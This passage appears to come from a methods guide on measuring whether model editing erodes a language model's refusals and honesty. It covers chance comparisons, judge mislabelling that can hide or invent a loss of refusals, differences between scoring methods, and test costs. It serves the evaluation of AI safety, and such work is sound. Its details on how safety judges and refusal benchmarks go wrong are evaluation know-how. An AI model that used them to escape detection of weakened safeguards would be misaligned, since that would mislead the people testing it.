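The result applies to one edited model and one order of edits, so a claim about the editor requires repeating the run with the edits shuffled into several different orders. With three checkpoints and several tests, one comparison may exceed the 3.84 threshold by chance. Choosing one main comparison in advance, such as HarmBench refusals after 10,000 edits, avoids this problem.

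### How judge errors affect the result

An error by the judge can look like a change in the model, and random errors tend to hide a real effect. If a judge mislabels 3% of replies at random, the errors add about 11 false changes in each direction to the first example, and the expected statistic drops from 17.9 to about 10.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create a false loss. If editing shortens replies, for instance, a judge that misclassifies short refusals will show a loss that didn't happen. Such errors can be large. Röttger and colleagues labelled responses by hand and found that Llama-2 without a system prompt fully refused 97.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, but GPT-4's labels gave 72.5%, a 25-point error that is four times the loss in the example.

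The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of requests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 models the requests from five safety benchmarks and scored the replies with each benchmark's method. For one set of requests, the share of the same replies marked unsafe ranged from 12% to 97%, depending on the scoring method. Models fine-tuned for a special field had the least stable rankings, and one moved by nine places. Edited models may be similarly sensitive to the scoring method.

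The tester should therefore keep the judge fixed across all checkpoints and publish its version, instructions and cut-off for harm. Changing the judge breaks comparisons with earlier work, as happened when *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-4o as the MASK judge to save money. It is also worth having a person read every pair of replies whose label changed (35 pairs in the example), without knowing which reply came from the edited model. Reading a random sample of the other pairs would give an estimate of how many real changes the judge missed.

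### What the tests cost

The full design tests ten models: the unedited one, plus three checkpoints each for the editor, the known-fact control and LoRA. HarmBench, XSTest and SimpleQA Verified together require 1,850 replies per model. MASK can require 6,000 more, because each example needs up to six replies. Using 200 MASK examples instead of 1,000 reduces the total to about 3,000 replies per model but makes the honesty score less precise.

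Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that labels all 440 SORRY-Bench replies in about 11 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for GPT-4o. Its chance-corrected agreement with human labels was 81%, against 79% for GPT-4o and 37% for a search for refusal phrases. Because they trained it on replies from ordinary models, its labels for edited models still need checking by hand.

How much the tests add to the total time depends on the editing method. At published speeds on Llama-3-8B, 10,000 edits take about 17 hours with AlphaEdit but only 12 minutes with UltraEdit, so with UltraEdit the tests could easily take longer than the editing. A laboratory that can't run the full design could run the coherence check, SORRY-Bench and XSTest on only the unedited and final models, which takes 990 replies per model. This would show whether refusals had changed, but not why, because that requires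 the other controls.
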